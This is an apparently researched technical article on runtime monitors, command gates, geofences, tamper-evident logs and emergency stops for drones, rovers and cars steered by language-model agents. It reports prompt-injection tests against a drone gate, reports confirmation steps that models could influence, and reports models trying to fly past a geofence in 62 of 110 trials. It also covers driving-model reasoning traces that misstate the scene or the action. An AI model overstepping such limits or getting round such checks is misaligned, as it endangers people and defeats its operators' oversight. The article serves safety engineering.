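# Runtime monitoring, tamper-evident logs and emergency stops for vehicles controlled by language-model agents

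## How a language model comes to control a vehicle

A language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. Many current models also take images as input. Engineers now connect these models to vehicles, where they can plan a rover's route, send commands to a drone or steer a car using its camera images. Nobody can predict a model's individual mistakes, and hostile text in its input can lead it to take harmful actions, so the people who deploy these models add safeguards. A runtime monitor observes the system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system violates a specified condition. A simple, well-tested fallback controller takes over when the main controller can no longer be trusted. An emergency stop brings the vehicle to the safest state it can reach. A tamper-evident log lets an inspector detect later changes to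 the record, though it may not prevent them.

Where this equipment attaches depends on the route from the model to the motors, and there are two common routes.

### Commands and trajectories

One way a language model can control a vehicle is as an agent, running in a loop in which it reads information, requests actions and reads their results. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as observe, reason, act and update memory, repeated until some condition ends it. The model outputs only text, and a separate program, the host application, runs the loop. When the model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request for one action such as "take off to 20 metres", the host application carries it out. On a drone, the model picks the destination and its request ends up at the autopilot, the onboard firmware that executes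 commands and keeps the aircraft stable in flight independently of the model.

Cars mostly need a driving VLA (vision-language-action model), which turns camera images directly into a trajectory, a short list of future positions with a time for each. Lower-level software then controls the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the trajectory. Many driving VLAs also produce a reasoning trace, a written account of the decision, before or alongside the action.

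A tool call is easier to check than a trajectory. It has a name and a few numbers, and a program can compare those numbers with fixed limits before the vehicle acts on them. A trajectory can be unsafe even if no single point on it is forbidden, because its safety depends on where the other cars and pedestrians will be when the vehicle gets there. The checking program therefore needs its own picture of the road.

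### DroneServer

DroneServer is an unusually well-documented agent system. Two engineers at the University of California, Irvine, built and tested it, and they describe it in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026). To replace the custom software that each pairing of model and drone had previously needed, they joined two existing standards. MAVLink is the message format that ground stations use to send commands to most open-source drones and receive measurements back. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a server describe its tools once so that any compatible host application can offer them to whichever model it runs.

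DroneServer sits between the two. It works with both dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. It offers 98 tools, but the automated tests exercised only 61 of them against autopilot code, and models chose only 58 during the scored trials. The server, the operator's machine and the links to the aircraft are all on a private network that accepts no connections from the public internet. Only the host application's requests to the model provider leave the network.

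### "Fly 60 metres north"

In one of the ten standard missions in the study, the model must fly a drone to "a point 60 metres due north of where it is standing now", at a height of 20 metres. It must then use telemetry (the vehicle's own measurements of position, speed, battery and mode, sent out as it moves) to confirm that the drone has arrived, and land it.

The operator types this into the host application. The host application adds the descriptions of all 98 tools, about 22,000 tokens (word fragments), and sends everything to the model provider. It repeats this on every turn of the conversation.

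The model's reply contains one or more tool calls. In a sensible sequence, the model reads the current position, arms the motors, takes off, waits until the drone reaches the right height, and then orders the move. If it gives the destination as coordinates, it must first convert the distance to degrees. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so 60 metres north is about 0.00054 degrees, and a misplaced decimal point could make it 600 metres. Ramos Silva and Burke added a tool for monitoring a movement because, they report, a model without one issues the takeoff and move commands in immediate succession and flies the drone into the ground.

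The host application passes each call to DroneServer, which applies a command gate, a check outside the model that every tool call must pass before it reaches the vehicle. Among other things, the gate checks the destination against a geofence, a boundary that the vehicle may not cross. DroneServer then either refuses the call and gives a reason that the model can read, or translates the call into a MAVLink message.

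The autopilot acknowledges the message to confirm that it has accepted the command, but the drone may still be 60 metres from its destination. Hundreds of times a second, the autopilot compares the aircraft's tilt and rotation with what the manoeuvre requires and adjusts the motors. It makes these corrections on board, without going through the model, the host application or the network. Meanwhile, the server stores telemetry from the drone. The model must request this telemetry with another tool call to get any information about whether the drone arrived.

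### Seconds above, milliseconds below

In the main set of trials, the median model turn took 0.65 to 3.05 seconds, depending on the model and the autopilot. A tool call took 172 to 502 milliseconds round trip, including 0.12 milliseconds for the safety checks. How the host application reaches the model can affect turn time more than the choice of model does. Models reached through a commercial routing service took 1.4 to 22.2 seconds a turn, and small models on a laptop took 14.5 to 35.3 seconds.

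On the real aircraft, the shortest interval between a decision and its effect was about 1.9 seconds with ArduPilot and about 4.6 seconds with PX4. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 23 metres in 4.6 seconds. An autopilot that makes 200 corrections a second makes about 900 in that time, so a slow model or a poor connection does not destabilise the drone. A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels about 20 metres during the fastest of the median conversational turns above and over 90 metres during the slowest, so a conversation of this kind is too slow to steer it. A driving VLA has to replace its trajectory far more often than these turns allow.

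The model also has no clock. It can wait only by making more tool calls, so the length of a wait depends on how many calls it makes and how long each turn takes. Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of "about ten seconds" in 110 simulated flights. The hovers lasted 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of them came within two seconds of the request. On real aircraft, prompts that set a minimum time and told the model to keep reading telemetry until it had passed succeeded in all five flights, while prompts that set a deadline failed in both flights that used them. Those samples are tiny, but the deadline failures are expected because a model cannot meet a deadline shorter than one turn plus one tool call. Any action with a real deadline therefore has to be handled by a lower layer, such as the autopilot. The autopilot already handled switching off the motors after landing. On every real flight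 where the aircraft's own log allowed a comparison, it had done so 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model's command arrived.

### Where to watch, stop and record

Each layer on this path gives access to something that the others lack.

| Layer | Time scale in DroneServer | What to watch | What to stop | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.65–3.05 s per turn | Its replies, and its reasoning trace if the provider supplies one | Nothing directly | Each reply as it arrives |
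| Host application | One cycle per turn | The operator's request, the tool calls and their results | The loop, and so all further commands | The full conversation |
| Tool server | 172–502 ms per call | Every command before it leaves | A single command | Each decision, with refusals |
| Autopilot | Hundreds of corrections a second | Telemetry | The current flight, by landing, returning or holding position | The onboard flight log |
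| Motors | Continuous | The vehicle itself, by eye or camera | Drive power | Video from outside |

The conversation shows what the model requested and the server's log shows what the gate let through, but only telemetry or the onboard log shows what the aircraft did. Keeping a record does not by itself protect it from editing. DroneServer only appends to its log but does not sign the entries, and Ramos Silva and Burke list the lack of signing among the system's known limitations.

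The middle part of the table does not apply to a driving VLA, which has no tool server or separate commands. An observer can watch the input images, the reasoning trace and trajectory the model produces, and the car's motion. Any check on the trajectory has to finish before the car has driven much of it.

### Halting the agent does not stop the vehicle

People use the word "stop" for several quite different things here, and confusing them is dangerous.

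An agent halt prevents the model from issuing further commands, for example by ending the host application, but it does not by itself stop the vehicle. If the operator halts the agent just after the drone has accepted the move north, the drone still flies the 60 metres and then hovers until a low battery or a lost link triggers one of the autopilot's safety routines.

DroneServer can upload a whole list of waypoints to the autopilot, which then flies them without further instructions. In one simulated survey, Ramos Silva and Burke killed the client program that had started the flight. Nothing was connected to the server for about four minutes, and in that time the aircraft reached four more items on its list. They designed the system this way so that a dropped connection would not ruin a survey, but it also means that killing the agent's program in an emergency has no effect on the flight.

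An emergency stop is a command, usually from a human, that acts on the vehicle. What it should do depends on the vehicle and the situation. A drone might land or fly back to its launch point, while a car might brake or pull over. DroneServer offers landing and return as emergency modes.

A motor cut removes drive power and is the most drastic kind of emergency stop. A slow rover comes to rest, but a car at speed rolls on and a four-rotor drone drops. In the Irvine tests, a human safety pilot cut the motors of two real drones by flipping a switch on a radio transmitter. Both fell from a hover inside a netted cage, and one rolled over on the way down before it settled upright and undamaged. The radio switch is out-of-band, meaning it uses a channel that does not pass through the model, its host application or its network link, so it works whatever state those are in.

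### The DroneServer trials

Most of the evidence about DroneServer comes from software-in-the-loop tests, in which real autopilot code flies a simulated vehicle. In the main trials, eleven model configurations from four providers flew eight of the ten missions, five times each on each autopilot, which gave 863 scored trials. Smaller groups of trials covered models accessed through a routing service, models running on a laptop, a mission that also used an online map, and a long survey. For comparison, a script without a language model flew the same missions.

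Ramos Silva and Burke ran 1,070 trials and scored 1,037, excluding 33 that were void or spoiled by faults in their own equipment. They judged success from telemetry and logs, never from the model's own report. Of the scored trials, 27 used real aircraft. These were small quadcopters flown in an outdoor cage about six metres across, with a safety pilot holding a radio override throughout. Ramos Silva and Burke present these flights as demonstrations that the approach can work and calculate no success rate from them.

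They also tested their own system. They acknowledge that they wrote the attacks on the safety checks themselves, ran them against a simulator, and had no outside team try to break in. Four scoring rules or test settings changed after flights had taken place, each in a way that made passing more likely. The one that affected the headline figure lowered the failure rate by 0.3 of a percentage point. They did not compare their system side by side with another group's. The trials are decent evidence of how this design handles ordinary requests and the attacks its builders thought of, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a determined outside attacker.

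### Two deployments

The most careful use so far has been on Mars. The Perseverance rover followed waypoints from Claude, Anthropic's model, for 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The model worked on Earth from orbital images and terrain-slope data. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that it wrote the drive commands in the rover's command language, building the path from ten-metre segments and then revising it. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

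Claude planned the route but did not drive the rover. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, and the rover's own navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints. NASA JPL describes the route as planned without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that the rover's drivers made minor changes to it. One change was at a narrow corridor, where ground-level photographs that Claude had not received gave a clearer view of the sand ripples beside it.

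Planning of this sort, in which the model finishes before the vehicle moves, is also common in drone research. In twelve of the 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, the model produced a program, a mission file or an interpreted instruction once and then had no further part in control. An agent halt is irrelevant in such a system, and safety depends mostly on the check before sending.

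On 18 February 2026 the American defence company Scout AI (2026) published a film of a military demonstration in central California, in which its Fury system directed a ground vehicle and several drones on real hardware. The company does not say when the test took place. A commander stated an objective, and Fury drew up a plan and submitted it for approval. It then sent structured instructions to each vehicle and changed the plan as the situation developed. The drones kept their existing flight controllers, so here too the model relied on separate software to keep them in the air.

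In the film, a drone destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a planning model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that delegated to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles. She writes that the strike ran "without real-time human intervention", but Scout AI claims it kept "a human operator in the loop for supervision". Both could be true if the commander approved the plan and then only watched. In that case, the most important safety feature would be a way to call off the strike, which neither account describes.

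## Checking tool calls before they reach the vehicle

Before a model's request can move a vehicle, it passes through ordinary software that can refuse it. In DroneServer, this software is the command gate. Ramos Silva and Burke attach the gate to each of the 98 tools when the server registers that tool, so a client cannot reach any tool without going through the checks.

MCP lets a server define the format of a call, but it has no gate of its own to stop a correctly formatted request that is unsafe, such as one to climb to 5,000 metres. Ramos Silva and Burke cite tests of another system, the Device Context Protocol, in which MCP's format checks rejected none of 138 attempts to exceed the caller's permissions and 1% of attempts that used prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

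### From request to execution

Suppose that the drone is hovering at 20 metres and the model requests the move 60 metres north. DroneServer handles the call in this order:

1. It authenticates the client that sent the call.
2. It checks the vehicle's current state.
3. It assigns the call to a danger tier. Reading a position is read-only and flying to a point is normal. Cutting the motors or opening a command shell on the aircraft is critical.
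4. It checks that this client has permission for this kind of call. A client with access only to telemetry can watch a flight but cannot command it.
5. It checks that the client has not made too many such calls too quickly.
6. If the call is critical, it demands a confirmation that applies to that call alone and soon expires. The move north needs none.
7. It compares the numbers in the call with fixed bounds on altitude, speed and coordinates.
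8. It checks the destination against the geofence. If the model is uploading a whole mission, the gate checks the mission before any of it reaches the autopilot.
9. It checks preconditions, for example that a drone is in the air before it flies somewhere.
10. It translates the call into a MAVLink message and sends it.
11. It writes the decision to the audit log, whether it allowed the call or refused it.

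The state check must come before the tier is assigned because disarming a drone, which switches off its motors, is routine on the ground and critical in the air. The bounds and geofence checks come after confirmation, so a confirmed call with an out-of-range value, such as 5,000 metres, still fails. Landing and returning to the launch point need no confirmation and have no rate limit, since a delay could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

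When a check fails, the model receives the name of the rule and a suggested remedy, which gives it a chance to recover. Models still completed 46 of the 67 ordinary simulated missions on ArduPilot that had at least one refused or failed call, and 39 of 74 such missions on PX4.

A gate can also change a call instead of refusing it. In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) describe a gate they built for simulated PX4 drones. It aborts any call that would cross the geofence, but moves an altitude outside the permitted band to a value within it. This keeps the mission going, but the drone flies at a height the model didn't choose. If a model asks for 60 metres to clear a 45-metre mast and the gate lowers this to 40, the drone hits the mast. A refusal is safer here because it forces the model to plan again. *PEACE* reports only preliminary experiments and gives no success rates. Of the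 108 test prompts written for it, eight tested safety violations.

The checks take very little time. DroneServer's took a median of 0.12 milliseconds across 80,551 logged calls in the main trials, and 95% took no more than 0.21 milliseconds. Saving the log entry took about another millisecond. *SINT Protocol* (2026), a preprint from SINT Labs, describes a comparable gate with four approval tiers and cryptographically signed permissions. The gate added 5.1 milliseconds or less to 99% of calls, during which a drone flying at 5 metres a second would travel less than 3 centimetres. SINT Labs has not yet tested it on a real robot.

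### Failing closed without trapping the vehicle

A gate fails closed if it refuses the call when the gate has a fault. For example, if DroneServer's geofence check crashes on a strange coordinate, the server blocks the call and logs the fault separately from ordinary decisions. A gate that failed open would let through the inputs its builders had not foreseen.

A check can also fail open without warning. ArduPilot has a geofence, but a single parameter can switch it off. PX4 uses different names for its fence parameters, so a program that looks for ArduPilot's names finds no fence there. DroneServer therefore keeps a separate geofence on the server. A new tool could similarly go unchecked if nobody wrote a rule for it, so an automated test checks that every tool above the read-only tier has either a rule or a written reason for its exemption.

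When telemetry is missing or out of date, DroneServer decides which commands to accept by whether they add or remove energy. It still accepts commands to land, return, hold position or make an emergency stop, but refuses to arm the motors, take off, navigate or start a mission until the telemetry comes back. Refusing every command would be unsafe in flight, because a drone that accepts no commands hovers until its battery runs low.

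A restriction can trap a drone. In one simulated flight, the model GLM-4.7-Flash looked up a hospital, flew the drone there, and then uploaded and enabled a geofence around the hospital. After that, none of its commands to bring the drone home were accepted. A gate could prevent this by refusing any new fence that excludes the launch point while the drone is in the air.

### Keeping the gate outside the model

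Without a gate, the same limits written into the model's instructions work only if the model follows them every time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow written policies in simulated retail and airline customer service. With no other safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for compliance and GPT-5 scored 83.7%. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong account although its instructions forbade it. Newer models may comply more often.

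A gate outside the model applies the same rules whatever text the model has read. Engineers can also test it without running a model. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an operator can also change the gate's rules for a new site without modifying the agent. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the paper's external layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions.

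Their comparison also shows a limit of checking only before execution. Several other methods filtered actions beforehand about equally well but detected none of the violations that arose during execution. Qin and colleagues' layer, which kept monitoring, detected 61.3% of them. A check before execution is based on conditions at that moment, so monitoring has to continue in case the wind changes or a person walks into the landing area.

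Putting the gate on a separate server does not help much if the model can take part in one of the checks. In tests with hostile instructions, DroneServer's confirmation steps, which the model could see, held up less well than its fixed limits on altitude, speed and position. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that confirmation should use a channel the model cannot write to, but they have not yet built one.

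### 110 orders to leave the permitted zone

In 110 of the main simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke tested the geofence by telling a model to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres due north. The model declined and sent no command in 48 of these trials. In the other 62 it attempted the flight, but the gate blocked it every time and no drone left the permitted zone.

Only the 62 attempts are evidence about the gate. They also show why it was needed, since without it more than half of the trials would have sent a drone towards a point 50 kilometres away. However, they all repeat essentially the same test. A destination 50 kilometres away is clearly outside the fence, so these trials reveal little about whether the gate would catch a point 2 metres beyond the boundary. Even a perfect score in 110 trials is compatible with a small failure rate.

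In the mission that used an online map, models looked up hospitals themselves, and the gate refused every destination outside the fence. During one real flight, the gate refused a target 30 metres outside the fence, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote 29 test cases that imitate a hostile or confused client, and the gate responded as intended in all of them. Four of these cases tested calls that the gate should allow, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would have passed. Six of the 29 checked that defects from an earlier review had not returned.

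### Rules about order and timing

A call can be acceptable by itself but dangerous because of what came before it. For example, a takeoff and a move north are both harmless unless the move starts before the drone has climbed. In the DroneServer trials, the most common type of failure (20 of 123) was sending the next command without checking that the drone had arrived.

DroneServer checks each command on its own against the vehicle's current state, so it can't easily enforce rules that depend on earlier events. One suitable rule would block horizontal moves after a takeoff command until telemetry shows the drone at the commanded height.

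Linear temporal logic is a standard notation for statements about the order of events. In this notation the rule is:

**G (takeoff → (¬move W at_height))**

"takeoff" and "move" are true at the step when the gate allows that command, and "at_height" is true when a recent measurement puts the drone within 1 metre of the commanded height. G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". W, or "weak until", requires the condition on its left to hold until the condition on its right becomes true, or for ever if that never happens.

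The G makes the rule apply to every takeoff, since the drone may land and take off again. The "until" is weak because the gate can hold back a move but cannot make a drone climb. A strong "until" would also require the drone to reach its height eventually, and nobody can show that a drone has broken that requirement while it might still be climbing. A timer solves this by raising an alarm if the drone has not reached the commanded height within 30 seconds of takeoff.

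To enforce the rule, the gate needs to remember the commanded height and whether a climb is in progress. With invented numbers, a flight could go like this:

| Time | Event | Measured height | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Model requests takeoff to 20 m | 0 m | Allows it and starts blocking moves |
| 1 s | Model requests move north | 0.8 m | Refuses, and suggests reading the height |
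| 7 s | Model requests move north | 12.5 m | Refuses again |
| 11 s | New telemetry arrives | 19.4 m | Stops blocking moves |
| 12 s | Model requests move north | 19.9 m | Allows it |

If telemetry stops arriving at 7 seconds, the gate keeps blocking the move. Landing remains available throughout because the rule covers only horizontal movement.

### Languages for writing the rules

Programmers could write each such rule directly into the gate's code, but a dedicated rule language makes the rules easier to read, review and change. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose one in which every rule has three parts. The trigger is an event, the check is a condition, and the enforcement is what happens if the condition holds. Their first example asks the user for approval when an agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family. A version of the takeoff rule would be:

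```
rule @climb_first
trigger move
check !at_height
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A developer still has to write the code that decides whether "at_height" is true.

AgentSpec can enforce a rule by stopping the action, asking a person, making the model reconsider, or carrying out a different action that the developer chose in advance. The usefulness of each option depends on the vehicle. A hovering drone can wait a minute for a person's answer, but a car approaching a junction cannot. Asking the model to reconsider returns the decision to the component that made the mistake.

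Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec, with hand-written rules, prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and every hazardous action in their simulated household tasks. It also produced full compliance in their driving scenarios, and its overhead was in milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules instead, 95.56% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The driving rules o1 wrote prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that rules drafted by a language model need formal validation before anyone relies on them, and the hazards that o1's rules missed support his argument.

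The short takeoff rule above needs no record of earlier calls because the drone's measured height gives the gate enough information about what has already happened. Other rules do need a record. For example, the gate cannot enforce "After changing a safety setting, read it back before takeoff" using only the drone's position and speed, which do not show whether anyone read the setting back. According to *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a system for checking temporal rules over tool calls, existing systems that intercept calls do little to analyze sequences of calls.

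Kamath and colleagues built a system, Agent-C, that keeps this record. It stores each call with its arguments and result, then tests whether the proposed call would break a rule. A rule can require one call to come before another and set conditions on the earlier call, for example that a login succeeded and that the account belongs to the customer. If the proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another. It can reject a call before the model has finished writing it if the model's internal probabilities are accessible, but with commercial models it has to request a whole new call.

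In their tests with openly available models, average compliance was 37.79% without safeguards, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C scored 100% because its design blocks any call that breaks a written rule, but this does not show that the rules were the right ones. These tests, too, came from customer service, where there is time to replace a rejected call, while a moving vehicle keeps moving as the model tries again.

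*MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that also blocks calls made in the wrong order, and each refusal message includes the call the model should make first. In the takeoff example, that call would be reading the drone's height. The system also prevents the agent from declaring a task finished while required steps remain. However, it uses a language model at runtime to interpret tasks and tool results written in ordinary language, so some of its decisions again depend on a model reading text correctly.

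### Estimating the chance of a violation

A rule against collisions is of little use if it takes effect only once a collision is unavoidable. A monitor can instead estimate how likely the vehicle is to break a rule later, given its current situation. One method uses a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the current one.

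For example, a drone flying near a geofence may be in a normal state, well inside the fence, or a risky state, close to the fence and heading outwards. From the normal state, it enters the risky state with probability 0.2 and otherwise completes its mission. From the risky state, it crosses the fence with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the normal state.

Let *n* be the chance of an eventual violation from the normal state and *r* the chance from the risky state. Then:

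*n* = 0.2*r*

*r* = 0.3 + 0.7*n*

The second equation adds the chance of crossing immediately to the chance of returning to normal and crossing later. Substituting it into the first gives *n* = 0.06 + 0.14*n*, so *n* = 0.06 / 0.86, which is about 7%. Then *r* is about 35%.

A monitor that intervenes when the risk exceeds 20% therefore does nothing in the normal state and acts as soon as the drone enters the risky state. Out of 100 flights, it would interrupt about 20 to prevent about 7 violations, so about 13 interruptions would be unnecessary. With a 5% threshold it would interrupt every flight at the start, and with a 40% threshold it would never act.

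### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) applies this method using chains learned from recorded behaviour. An expert first chooses a few true-or-false conditions that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard counts how often each state leads to another in the recordings and converts the counts into probabilities. In one household example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of 16.85%. The standard version also adds one to the count of every physically possible step, so that a possible step missing from the recordings does not get a probability of zero.

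ProbGuard can also handle deadlines. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds of a green light if the way is clear. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and treats it as a violation if the countdown reaches zero while the car is still stationary.

While the system runs, ProbGuard looks up the current state, calculates the probability that the system will remain safe, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold, θ. The 20% risk limit in the drone example corresponds to θ = 0.8. The intervention can be a warning added to the model's prompt, a halt, or a switch to another controller.

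The ProbGuard team tested it on seven driving scenarios that ended in a violation, and separately on drives that stayed safe. This table shows the average warning time in seconds before each violation, with the false-alarm rate on safe drives in the last row:

| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
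| Red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Failure to stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard warned before every violation, but some of the warnings were useless. At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One came 0.01 seconds before, less time than the calculation takes (about 0.1 seconds). The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the alarm did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

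These driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. The household tests used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, in simulated homes. Without monitoring, 40.63% of its runs were unsafe and it completed 59.38% of its tasks. Halting the agent at θ = 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.60% but also cut completed tasks to 10.42%. Adding a warning to the prompt at the same threshold left 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% of tasks completed. However, the warning protects only if the model follows it.

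The household calculation took about 430 milliseconds per decision when done from scratch. Calculating the answers for all states in advance reduced this to under 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. In the driving tests the overhead averaged 101 milliseconds, during which a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 3 metres. This delay is acceptable for a warning given several seconds ahead but not for emergency braking.

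The small amount of data is a more serious weakness. The ProbGuard team learned each driving chain from 30 recordings, but calculates that 185 to 1,016 would be needed for 95% confidence that the predicted probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. In the drone example, 30 flights would enter the risky state about seven times, and there is an 8% chance that none of those visits would lead to the drone crossing the fence. ProbGuard's adjustment would then estimate the chance of crossing from the risky state as 1 in 9 instead of 3 in 10. With the other probability unchanged, the estimated eventual risk would be about 14% instead of 35%, and a monitor with a 20% threshold would never intervene.

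More recordings would not help if the states leave out something important. If wind is not among the conditions that define a state, two drones at the same distance from the fence are in the same state even when one is flying in a strong wind. For these reasons, a learned chain is better suited to early warnings than to deciding which commands to allow. Fixed bounds and explicit rules about order are more predictable, and engineers can test them one at a time.

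### What a gate cannot judge

A gate can block a command only if somebody has described what makes it unsafe. If the operator wants a survey of the north field and the model sends the drone to the south field, every waypoint may still be inside the fence and at a legal height, so the gate would allow the commands.

A rule-based gate also misses hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. DroneServer's geofence is a flat outline on a map, and the gate in *PEACE* checks only the altitude and the horizontal distance from the takeoff point. Neither would detect a crane that went up last week or a cable across a valley. An engineer can later add a rule for cranes, but to apply it the gate also needs a sensor or a map that shows where they are.

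A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if its data are wrong. Altitude is especially prone to this because drones measure it from several reference points. Suppose the launch site is 150 metres above sea level and the model instructs the drone to fly 20 metres above the site. If the software receiving the command measures altitude from sea level instead, the command directs the drone to a point 130 metres underground. A bounds check that allows 0 to 120 metres would still accept the 20. Ramos Silva and Burke found five errors of this general kind in their own code. In one, the reference point itself had moved, because the autopilot resets it to the drone's location each time the motors are armed.

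Ramos Silva and Burke found a similar problem with the battery reading. The documentation for a software library described the remaining charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, but on ArduPilot the library returned 77 for a battery at 77%. A rule to return home below 0.25 would never have taken effect, so they corrected the conversion.

The sensor can also be wrong. On one of the real drones, nearby electronics heated the barometer, which measures height from air pressure. Air from the propellers cooled it at takeoff, and each degree of cooling falsely added 0.5 to 0.9 metres to the measured height. The autopilot descended to compensate, while the displayed altitude stayed steady. The takeoff rule would have failed here as well, because the gate would have used the same false height and allowed the move north while the drone was still too low.

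## Monitoring the model's stated reasoning

A rule-based gate can let through a survey of the wrong field, but many models produce a reasoning trace that may show the mistake. An agent might write that it will survey the south field, and a driving VLA might write that it is slowing for a red light. A runtime monitor can compare these statements with the operator's request, the scene and the action that follows.

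### Truth, match and cause

Suppose a car approaches a junction and its driving VLA writes "stop because the light is red". The designer of a monitor can ask:

- Is the text true of the scene? The light must be red, and stopping must be safe.
- Does the action match the text? The trajectory must bring the car to a stop.
- Did the reasoning cause the action? The model might have stopped anyway because of a stationary lorry ahead.

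A monitor can raise useful alarms even if nobody knows whether the model's stated reasoning influences its trajectory. If the light is red and the text calls for a stop, a trajectory that crosses the junction is wrong, however the model arrived at it. The text and the trajectory are both responses to the same scene, so if they conflict, at least one of them is mistaken.

But the monitor misses a fault in the model if the stated reasoning is not what caused the action. In the lorry example, the text is true and the car stops, so the monitor raises no alarm. A thousand stops like this are no evidence that the model responds to red lights. The first time there is no lorry, the model may write the same sentence and drive through the red light. The monitor can catch that trajectory only once the model has produced it, perhaps a few seconds before the car reaches the junction.

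A check that only compares the text with the trajectory also misses errors that the two share. A model that fails to notice a cyclist may write "keep lane" and plan a trajectory that stays in the lane and hits the cyclist. A person who looked at the scene would reject the text as unsafe, but the check would find no conflict.

### A third of the traces were unreliable

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving VLA from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters. Ten times a second, the model produces a short reasoning trace and a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues ran it in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and collected 150 trace-trajectory pairs.

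Annotators first judged whether each trace was reliable enough to check a trajectory against. The camera images had to support every fact the model used to justify the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre had to be safe, and the facts had to be a sensible reason for it. They watched the camera video but did not see the trajectory, so it could not influence their verdict on the trace.

Of the 150 traces, 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim the images did not support, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent. Six of these traces failed in two ways. In one case the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In another it proposed moving left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane.

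Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. It was 81% for keeping to the lane (61 of 75 traces) and 77% for following another vehicle (40 of 52), but 38% for changing lanes (16 of 42). For accelerating to overtake, 3 of 10 traces were reliable, and for giving way, 3 of 8. The traces were least reliable for the last three manoeuvres, where a second opinion would be most useful because the car's path may cross someone else's.

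Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so their figure of one third is not an estimate for everyday driving. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second independently labelled ten of them and agreed about reliability on nine. People screened out unreliable traces by hand in this study, but a working monitor would also have to do this automatically.

### Comparing a sentence with a trajectory

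In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable traces, the trajectory was inconsistent with the text. A trajectory counted as inconsistent if, for example, it stayed in the lane after the model announced a lane change, or only slowed down when the text called for a full stop.

Software finds this comparison difficult because the text refers to lanes, crossings and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of positions and headings. Yu and colleagues built three monitors:

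- A rule-based monitor translated the text and the trajectory into a fixed set of labels, using a dictionary of 200 phrases for the text, and checked whether the labels matched.
- A waypoint monitor gave the text and the raw positions to a judge, usually a language model, which scored their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm.
- A lane-aware monitor gave the judge the same information and also the car's position relative to its lane, which it calculated from a detailed map.

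They compared the monitors using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of inconsistent trajectories that raise an alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor caught 21 of the 26 inconsistent trajectories and raised 4 false alarms. Its precision was 0.84 (21/25) and its recall was 0.81 (21/26), for an F1 of 0.82. Given only the raw positions, the same judge caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61.

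A monitor that raised an alarm on every trajectory would score 0.41 on this set, so a score of 0.61 is less impressive than it looks. The rule-based monitor scored 0.38, below that baseline.

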